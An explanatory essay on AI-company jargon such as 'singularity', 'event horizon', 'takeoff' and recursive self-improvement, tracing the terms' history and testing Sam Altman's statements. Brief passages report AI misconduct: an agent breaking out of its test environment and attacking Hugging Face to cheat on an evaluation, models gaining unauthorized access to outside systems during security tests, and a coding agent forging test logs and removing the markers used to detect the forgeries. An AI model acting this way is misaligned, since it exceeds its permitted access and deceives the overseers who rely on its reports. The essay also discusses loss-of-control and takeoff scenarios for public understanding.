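# Jargon in AI company communications and how to interpret it for the public

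## What AI companies say and where they say it

AI companies describe their progress in specialized terms. Some come from physics ("singularity", "event horizon") and others from decades of speculation about thinking machines ("takeoff", "superintelligence", "recursive self-improvement"). Another term, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), refers to a goal that several of these companies set when they were founded. Chief executives use these terms in essays, interviews and investor documents, but most people see them in headlines, without a definition.

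Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said on three occasions how close he thinks the world is to the singularity. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On July 25, 2026, he told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). In an episode of *The a16z Show* released on December 6, 2026, he agreed with "the SF crowd", meaning San Francisco's technology circles, that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026).

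The December remark puts the singularity ahead of us, since an eve comes before the day, while the July remark puts us inside it. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole and the singularity lies further in, so a traveler could be past the horizon in 2025 and still on the eve of the singularity in late 2026. On that reading, only the July remark conflicts with the others. But the essay also contains the phrase "the singularity happens bit by bit". If the word means a process that takes years, "in" and "on the eve of" may be two loose descriptions of the same period. The December conversation does not settle which reading is right. In it, Altman also asked, "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?", and then discussed discoveries that today's models can already make.

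The singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, as Sanders points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (2026), so an ordinary reader has no way to decide whether it is near. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that "none of them has actually defined what they mean", referring to the chief executives, in a remark quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Altman's rivals do not agree on usage either. Elon Musk has been saying since January 2026 that we are in the singularity, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

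We can't tell from the wording alone whether this is salesmanship or a sincere report. In the December interview, Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but still asked for limits on how fast AI may improve itself because, as Sanders quotes him, his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high". If the wording is only marketing, his request for limits on his own product needs explaining, as does the change from "in" in July to "on the eve of" in December if it is a careful report.

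### Models, agents, benchmarks and labs

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function that a company fits to huge amounts of text. This process, known as training, sets billions of internal numbers called parameters. Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney stress that these numbers stay fixed after training, so a model does not learn while people use it, and making the model itself smarter takes another training run.

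An agent is software that runs a language model in a loop to work through a long task step by step, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. The software keeps the goal outside the model and gives it to the model again on each pass through the loop.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an agent that proposed changes to its own code, built by a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI working with the researcher Jeff Clune. The agent made one change at a time and was tested after each on SWE-Bench, a common coding benchmark. After 80 generations, its score had risen from 20% to 50%. This is a real gain on those programming problems, but it doesn't show how well the agent would do other work. The agent also rewrote only the code around its language model and did not retrain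 the model itself.

"Frontier lab" is the AI industry's name for a company that trains the most capable current models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". A company needs annual revenue of at least $500 million to count as one, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Seven channels

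A frontier AI lab communicates publicly through at least seven kinds of documents and appearances, and the consequences it faces for a false statement vary widely among them.

| Channel | Main audience | What a false statement costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Personal essay | The public, journalists, possible recruits | Reputation |
| Podcast or interview | Technology enthusiasts, then everyone who sees the headline | Reputation; at a listed company, possibly a shareholder lawsuit |
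| Launch post or company research post | Customers, programmers, the press | Disappointed customers; penalties for false advertising |
| Research paper | Other researchers | Failed replications, public correction |
| System card (a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks) | Safety researchers, regulators | In California, a fine for misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
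| Contract | The other party and its lawyers | Damages, or loss of the deal |
| Securities filing | Investors and the financial regulator | Lawsuits from investors; prison for deliberate fraud |

The tone of podcasts and interviews is relaxed, sometimes by design. The transcript of Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (October 2026) opens with the host, John Collison, saying "We're going off script. Just having a beer". Some interviewers hold themselves to a stricter standard. The introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* explains that although OpenAI is not a public company, the interviewer treats the talk like one with a public company's chief executive, and so publishes the full transcript. Without a transcript, small hedges tend to get lost. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence*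 (2026) quotes Altman's July remark as "We are now in the singularity", omitting the word "like".

Company posts fall in the middle, and their tone depends on the legal risk. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a sale of shares. The notice is short and dry. Anthropic issued it under Rule 135 of the Securities Act, which limits what a company can say about a planned offering to a few basic facts, and it includes a statement that it is not an offer to sell anything. Three days later, Anthropic published a very different research post. According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in it that Claude, Anthropic's model, now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, and that this path led toward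 recursive self-improvement. The two figures are specific enough to be proved wrong, which is a strength, but only someone with access to Anthropic's records could do so.

On June 8, OpenAI disclosed its confidential IPO filing with the plain remark "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", and the same day Altman published an expansive vision of the future of AI, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026).

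AI companies used to publish system cards voluntarily. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish transparency reports, and a published system card can meet that requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The ban applies wherever the statement is made, so a careless remark on a podcast could in principle fall under it. Talk of being "in the singularity" almost certainly does not, because it isn't a definite claim about a catastrophe.

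The penalty is also light. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, and exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

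Contracts and investor documents cover matters that essays can leave out. In a private document resembling a prospectus, OpenAI told investors that Microsoft supplies "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and listed that dependence as a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit" and did not mention Microsoft.

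An error has the most serious consequences in the registration statement, or S-1, which an American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. If the S-1 contains a materially false statement, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Anthropic's S-1 became public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts over 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the document. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made before its own listing. In its S-1, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests.

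Mills found this filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely and takes the danger of extinction seriously, thought it played that danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He also noticed that the S-1 refers to recursive self-improvement as "closing the loop" and presents it as the core of the business plan, whereas the June post had presented it as a reason for the whole industry to consider a pause. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve it.

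Legal liability therefore does not make a document neutral. A company that lists a risk has some protection if the risk later comes true, so lawyers list as many risks as they can, and a risk factor is a poor guide to how likely the company thinks an event is. Liability is greatest for specific statements of fact. American courts generally treat vague optimism as "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on. Optimistic claims that use a term with no defined threshold, such as "We are in the singularity", are especially vague and would be hard to punish in any of the seven channels.

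The companies also differ in the consequences they face for what they say. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its executives now speak to investors who can react, and sue, within hours. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI. He made all three of his statements about the singularity as the head of a private company, through the two channels where a mistake has the least serious consequences.

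### Four kinds of sentence

Even within one document, sentences differ in what would make them true. *The Gentle Singularity* mixes four kinds, often in neighboring paragraphs.

Some sentences state a present fact. Altman writes that "the average query" to ChatGPT uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. The arithmetic is right, since 0.34 watt-hours is about 1,200 joules, which a one-kilowatt oven uses in 1.2 seconds. To check the 0.34 figure itself, someone would need to know what counts as an average query, which the essay does not explain, and then measure the electricity used.

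A capability claim concerns what a system can do now. The essay's example is that 2025 brought agents that "can do real cognitive work". The right way to check this is to give an agent a set of tasks and count how many it completes, but someone must first decide which tasks count as real cognitive work and how often an agent may fail at them and still pass. Altman also reports hearing from scientists that they are "two or three times more productive" with AI. This is the scientists' own impression, and checking whether their output really doubled would require comparing similar work done with and without the tools. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* doesn't make this distinction, and presents both the scientists' impression and the electricity figure as field notes from someone who is "not speculating".

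The forecasts in this essay have dates, which makes them more useful than most. Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". The test for this should be written down beforehand, because almost any result can be judged a novel insight, or not, after the fact. His forecast for 2027 can hardly turn out false, because he wrote only that the year "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

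AI companies also use metaphors. Altman writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world". No measurement can test this, and the only useful check is to ask what the speaker would say literally instead. He also calls the present use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", just after conceding that it is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. That concession is an important fact about the present, but the word "larval" adds a forecast, with no date, that the present use will develop into full recursive self-improvement.

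The essay's first sentence, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", is harder to classify than any of these. It is phrased as a present fact, and Kahn reports that some people on social media read it that way and speculated about what new development had prompted it, while others accused Altman of "shameless hype". Its key words are metaphors. If "event horizon" means a point of no return, the sentence is also a prediction that nothing will now stop or reverse the process, and Altman gave no date or test for it.

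## Singularity and event horizon

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value, usually because it approaches infinity there. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Physicists use the word for a similar failure in their equations for gravity. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* places it at the center of a black hole, where gravitational forces become infinite. Technology writers borrowed the word as an analogy. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function in their analogy is the rate of progress.

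The comparison leaves open whether progress itself would become infinite or people would only lose the ability to predict it, and whether either would take an afternoon or several decades. The writers who popularized the term gave different answers.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first recorded use of "singularity" in this sense is secondhand. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who had died the year before. They had discussed how technology and human life were changing ever faster, which seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The passage does not mention thinking machines or give a date. Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and comments that von Neumann seems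 to have had ordinary technical progress in mind.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the step on which the argument depends. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than any that people could design. If people designed the first such machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under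 control". He expected it to be built before 2000.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in the 1993 paper, which he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will be much faster and will include making still greater minds in still less time. He called this a singularity because, beyond it, "our models must be discarded" and different rules apply. Drawing an analogy with evolution, he noted that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through the possibilities in their heads. He expected the next step to be as large.

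Vinge wrote that the new minds could be AI programs, computer networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. He insisted that they be superhuman, which he called "the essence of the Singularity". Without that, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. If the Singularity never came, he thought hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

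The word reached a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of it as "a future period", not a point, when technological change becomes so fast and so deep in its effects "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with their machines around 2045, which would multiply human intelligence a billionfold. That increase is finite, and anything that doubles every year would reach it in about thirty years.

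In reply to Altman's July 2026 remark, the University of Sydney (2026) published an article stating that "The term has a precise meaning", namely Vinge's. That definition is reasonable, but it does not match how people use the word. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate sense (intelligence grows explosively, as Good described, whether or not it goes to infinity). He treats the moderate sense as the core of the term, although Good called it an "intelligence explosion".

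### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who founded a research institute on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the most useful classification of ideas about the singularity. His short essay divides them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
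| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything that comes after such minds | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that nobody can predict that far. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, since faster minds would outpace Moore's law. Those two schools also contradict each other. If nobody can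 predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can predict that those minds will keep improving until physics stops them.

Yudkowsky belongs to the third school, so he is not neutral, but the distinctions are sound regardless. They are more useful for sorting claims than people, since Vinge makes all three claims in his 1993 paper: he bases his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, describes a runaway, and concludes that our models of the future will fail. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's event horizon the original meaning of "singularity", while Chalmers takes Good's explosion as the core one. Because the meaning is disputed, nobody can show that Altman is using the word wrongly, but readers can ask which of the three claims he is making.

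Reporters also have to ask what "singularity" means, and they often get different answers. Stanciuc defines it as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, which is close to Vinge's meaning. Axios defines it as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution", which is the start of Good's process. A company could arguably reach that moment while its staff still followed everything that was happening. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, describing the latter as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. This description attributes Vinge's strong claim to Kurzweil. Kurzweil is partly responsible for the confusion, because he has written of a "rupture in the fabric of human history" while drawing smooth curves through it.

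### Exponential growth never reaches a singular point

The difference between the schools is easiest to see in two small equations. Let x be some measure of AI capability and x′ its rate of growth.

In the first equation, x′ = kx, x grows at a rate proportional to its current size, as money does at compound interest. The solution is x = x(0) × e^(kt), where e is about 2.718 and t is time. If x(0) = 1 and k = 1 per year, x is about 2.7 after one year, about 22,000 after ten, and a 44-digit number after a hundred. Because x has a finite value at every date, the equation has no singularity.

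In the second equation, x′ = kx², growth is proportional to the square of x, so doubling x makes growth four times as fast instead of twice as fast. The solution follows from 1/x, which falls at the constant rate k. With the same starting values, 1/x begins at 1 and falls by 1 per year, so x = 1/(1 − t). After exactly one year, at t = 1, 1/x reaches zero and the formula for x requires dividing by zero.

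| Time in years | x′ = x (exponential) | x′ = x² (finite-time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Only the second curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. The exponential doubles every 0.69 years forever. The second curve takes half a year to double the first time, a quarter of a year the next time, then an eighth, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within one year. Any power above 1 also makes the curve reach infinity in a finite time. With x′ = x^1.1, this takes ten years.

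Yudkowsky described a process of this second kind in a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI programs running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

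No real quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out an infinite speed, and that finite energy alone would also rule it out. When a model predicts infinity, it no longer describes what it was built to describe, and something it left out, such as a shortage of energy or chips, now limits the growth. This is the best mathematical interpretation of Vinge's remark about discarding our models. The date at which the formula breaks down is therefore only a limit on how long the growth can continue in that form.

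Both equations also assume that capability is a single number. Chalmers states this assumption and grants that someone might reject it. Riemer and Peter do, holding that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, according to The Week.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This describes an exponential accurately. If you move forward by one doubling and halve the vertical scale, the curve looks exactly the same, so there is no bend where the steep part begins. No point on the curve can therefore be a horizon or a singularity, which undercuts the essay's title and opening line.

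Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, uses the same curve to argue against the claim that we've reached the singularity. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he points out that the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so feeling that we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are. Altman agrees about the curve's shape but takes it as reassurance that the change will feel manageable.

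However, the essay does not stick to this curve. Altman also wrote that if AI lets researchers do ten years of work in one year, or even one month, the rate of progress will be "quite different". Research would go 10 or 120 times as fast. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate per year, so a jump like that would put progress on a steeper curve. If each gain in capability raised the pace again, growth would resemble the second equation. The central dispute about takeoff is whether AI research has feedback that strong.

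Early measurements would not show which curve growth is following. After a tenth of a year, the two columns in the table agree to two decimal places, and growth that will later level off can look the same. The curves differ in whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. Checking this requires measurements over several doublings, using a measure of capability that keeps the same meaning throughout.

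### What a black hole's horizon is like

Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get out, not even light. TechRound explained Altman's phrase in this way, as a point of no return.

What a traveler feels when crossing the event horizon depends on the size of the black hole. Gravity pulls harder on the feet of someone falling feet first than on the head, and near a black hole with the mass of ten suns, the difference would tear a person apart before the horizon. At the horizon of the black hole at the center of our galaxy, which has the mass of about four million suns, the difference over two meters is about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, too little to feel. There is also no barrier or marker at the horizon. After crossing it, the traveler reaches the singularity within about a minute, and no rocket can reverse the fall.

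Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea of an event horizon to AI in 2026, when he spoke to Business Insider about whether people would know they had entered the singularity. He said, as quoted in The Week, that someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before".

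If a crossing can pass unnoticed, as Bostrom suggests, then the ordinariness of daily life in 2026 does not refute Altman's claim that we have crossed the event horizon. It does not support the claim either, because life would also seem normal if we were nowhere near one. Altman's essay comes close to treating this normality as a point in his favor, since he writes right after the opening claim that things are "much less weird" than they seem like they should be. Bostrom was more cautious about where AI stands. He saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems cannot keep learning, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

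Physicists define an event horizon as the boundary of the region from which light will never escape. Where that boundary lies depends on the future, including what later falls into the black hole, so no local measurement can locate it exactly. Bostrom's image also leaves out this difficulty. If the analogy holds, no test in 2025 could have shown whether Altman's opening sentence was true.

### What would be irreversible?

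People could mean several things by calling AI development irreversible. The weakest claim is that nobody can unlearn how to build a language model. That was already true years before Altman's essay, and it doesn't prevent anyone from stopping further work. For example, nearly every government has agreed not to make nerve gas, even though chemists still know how.

Vinge had a stronger argument, about competition. He wrote that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood and feared the threat. If he was right, the point of no return came before 1993, and nothing special happened in 2025. But his claim is about politics, and a lasting agreement among governments and companies would prove it wrong. Vinge also thought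 that people could still influence how the change begins.

Loss of control is the meaning closest to the physics. It would mean that people try to switch the machines off and can't. This can be clearly tested, and the evidence so far goes against it. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI was able to shut the models down even in this case, the most alarming in the coverage of Altman's July remark. This is evidence against loss of control but says little about competition, because being able to switch off one company's models during a test is much less than being able to stop the whole industry.

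"Event horizon" also has an older use in AI writing, unrelated to a point of no return. *FAI FAQ draft* attributes to Vinge the idea that superintelligence is an event horizon beyond which people cannot model the future, and Yudkowsky named his second school after that idea. The metaphor is loose, because the equations of physics still work at a black hole's horizon and fail only at the singularity, but it does capture that nobody outside the horizon can see in.

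When Altman said in June 2025 that we were past the event horizon, he can't have meant that the future was opaque in Vinge's sense, because he went on to describe so much of it. He predicted what would arrive in 2026 and 2027, and said that in the 2030s people would still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". He did concede that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035.

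Whether anyone could observe the crossing depends on which of these is meant. Researchers could detect a runaway of Good's kind from shrinking doubling times, if they had a stable measure. If Vinge's limit on prediction were reached, careful forecasters who used to do well on questions about the coming year would begin to do no better than chance. Vinge expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved, and the weeks after it to be hard to overlook. People could discover a point of no return only by trying to turn back, so the claim that we have passed it can't be refuted until someone seriously tries.

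### Testing the three statements

Altman used the phrases "past the event horizon" in June 2025, "in the singularity" in July 2026, and "on the eve of the singularity" in December 2026. The first and third fit the picture of a black hole, but the second does not fit between them. Inside the horizon every path leads inward, so a traveler who had reached the singularity in July could not be approaching it in December. Either the July or the December remark was wrong, or the meaning of "singularity" changed between them.

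Some of this may be loose wording, since he made both remarks on podcasts. He may also be unsure. In January 2025, before any of the three statements, he had posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." That uncertainty could explain why he said "in" one month and "on the eve" another, although he expressed no doubt in either remark.

The best defense of him is that he means a gradual process with no single moment when it happens. He set out this view in the essay a year before the "in" remark, so his defenders didn't invent it afterward. He wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." In the July interview, he also described the change as following a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. Others in the industry also suggest a gradual change. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that we are "standing in the foothills of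 the singularity", according to Axios.

This reply makes "in the singularity" consistent with the essay, but it has three problems. First, it misuses the black hole metaphor. A traveler can cross a large event horizon without noticing, whereas the forces at the singularity grow without limit, so the gradual, unnoticed change Altman describes fits the horizon better. Second, a gradual process does not have an eve. He could mean the eve of the steep part, but his own smooth curve doesn't have one. Third, Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the singularity begins while people are still in control and life still feels normal, each new capability can count as another sign of it, and it becomes hard to say what would count against it.

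"On the eve" makes sense only if a definite event lies ahead, and the December conversation contains a candidate. Sanders quotes Altman on what might happen if "we push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement without people in the loop. Altman wanted limits on its speed, and also a cap on how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In Vinge's terms, he was asking the world to stop short of the singularity. That position is coherent and more modest than "past the event horizon", since a limit is worth asking for only if people can still enforce it. Someone who thinks there is no way back but still some choice of speed could hold both views, though a traveler falling past an event horizon can't choose how fast to fall.

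On the most charitable reading, Altman used these terms to mean three different things: in 2025, that the process could no longer be stopped; in July 2026, that a period of very fast change had begun; and in December, that machines would soon be able to take over AI research. He could sincerely believe all three, but they need different evidence, and a listener who hears "singularity" in July and again in December cannot tell that its meaning has changed.

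Of the three claims, the December one comes closest to one that outsiders could check. Axios reported in August 2026 that people at the leading companies still chose research goals, validated results and oversaw computing infrastructure. An outsider with enough access could find out when they stop doing so. Altman gave no date, and he told his hosts that he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

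## Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than them. He classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts also says that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

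Bostrom treated the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve further. An AI that works on its own improvement adds to the effort. Progress speeds up if that effort grows faster than the difficulty, and researchers have since tried to measure both.

### One lab or the whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected that a single project could build an AI able to redesign itself, which might then go from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought AI would advance through many small innovations, spread across firms that trade with and copy one another, so no single team would get far ahead. He also thought change could be fast, and has argued that an economy run by machines could double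 in weeks or months. They disagreed mainly over whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that takeoff would probably be slow, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and so comes first. He defined a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year and needs more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any global growth on record.

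A slow takeoff could also feel sudden. An example on the web forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, assumes that AI can do any work people do and that its output triples every year. If AI output starts at about 1% of human output, it matches human output in four years and reaches three times that level in five. Total output roughly doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth. With a little ordinary growth in what people produce, this just qualifies as a slow takeoff.

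Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the argument that a worse version comes first. He pointed out that an hour before physicists in Chicago got the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost did, and it had no effect on the world. Christiano himself has put the chance that economic output will double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 30%. Other forecasters object to using economic output as a measure at all, because people could lose control of AI well before growth figures rise.

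Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

Writing in Fortune in June 2025, Kahn defined "takeoff" differently, as "the moment AI begins to self-improve", and placed Altman in the slow, "or at least, slowish", camp. Altman's statement that "the takeoff has started" means something different under each definition.

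| Whose definition | When takeoff starts | What "the takeoff has started" asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI reaches roughly human level | AI already matches people, and the climb to superintelligence has begun |
| Christiano | No set start; the test gives only the speed, after the fact | World output is on its way to doubling in a few years or less |
| Davidson | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks by value | AI could already do a fifth of the world's mental work |
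| Kahn | AI begins to improve itself | AI now contributes to building better AI |

In Bostrom's sense, the sentence was premature by Altman's own account, since he described the AI of 2025 in the same essay as "something close to AGI". In Kahn's sense, it was true but much less dramatic. Nobody had measured whether it was true in Davidson's sense.

### A ladder for recursive self-improvement

Kahn's definition depends on what "self-improve" means, and "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is as loose a term as "takeoff". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Interconnects'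 *Lossy self-improvement* defines it as a closed loop that leads to an intelligence explosion, which makes the outcome part of the definition.

The philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses the term very broadly. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By Ord's definition every frontier lab is already engaged in RSI, while by Favaro and Clark's none is. It is clearer to say which parts of the research AI has taken over:

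1. AI writes code for researchers.
2. AI runs experiments, from setting them up to analyzing the results.
3. AI chooses which research directions to pursue.
4. AI builds its successor unaided.

A lab can be on several rungs at once, so a claim about RSI should also include how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's figure of over 80% of code written by AI, up from low single digits in January 2025, overstates how much of the research AI does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of the company's R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

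AI has run experiments with little human help. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. There is less evidence that AI can choose research directions. It sometimes predicts better than experts which ideas will work, but Axios reported in August 2026 that people still set the research goals at the leading companies. No lab has reported that an AI built its successor unaided.

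The growing length of the tasks that AI can complete helps explain how quickly it has moved through the early stages of automating AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that in 2022 AI could complete tasks that would take a person about 30 seconds, and that by 2026 it could complete tasks that would take about 12 hours. He argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours. Deciding which of those tasks are worth doing is a separate skill that task length does not measure.

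Altman's phrase "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" describes the weakest form of the idea. He wrote that existing tools would "aid us in creating better AI systems", which leaves people in charge of the research. Stronger forms may require further inventions and are not guaranteed to follow, although the word "larval" suggests natural growth. For example, an AI that writes good code may never learn to choose good research questions.

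Some systems can sound higher on the ladder than they are. The Sakana AI agent raised its own coding score by changing the code around its language model, but it isn't on the top rung because the model itself never changed. Ord considers such a loop very unlikely to lead to runaway improvement, because gains from redesigning the surrounding code would soon run out if the model stayed the same. The agent also needed supervision. According to Kahn, it sometimes forged logs of tests it had not run, and when the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries.

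### When feedback speeds progress up

The ladder describes who does the research. More automation doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because improvements also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation may not produce an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

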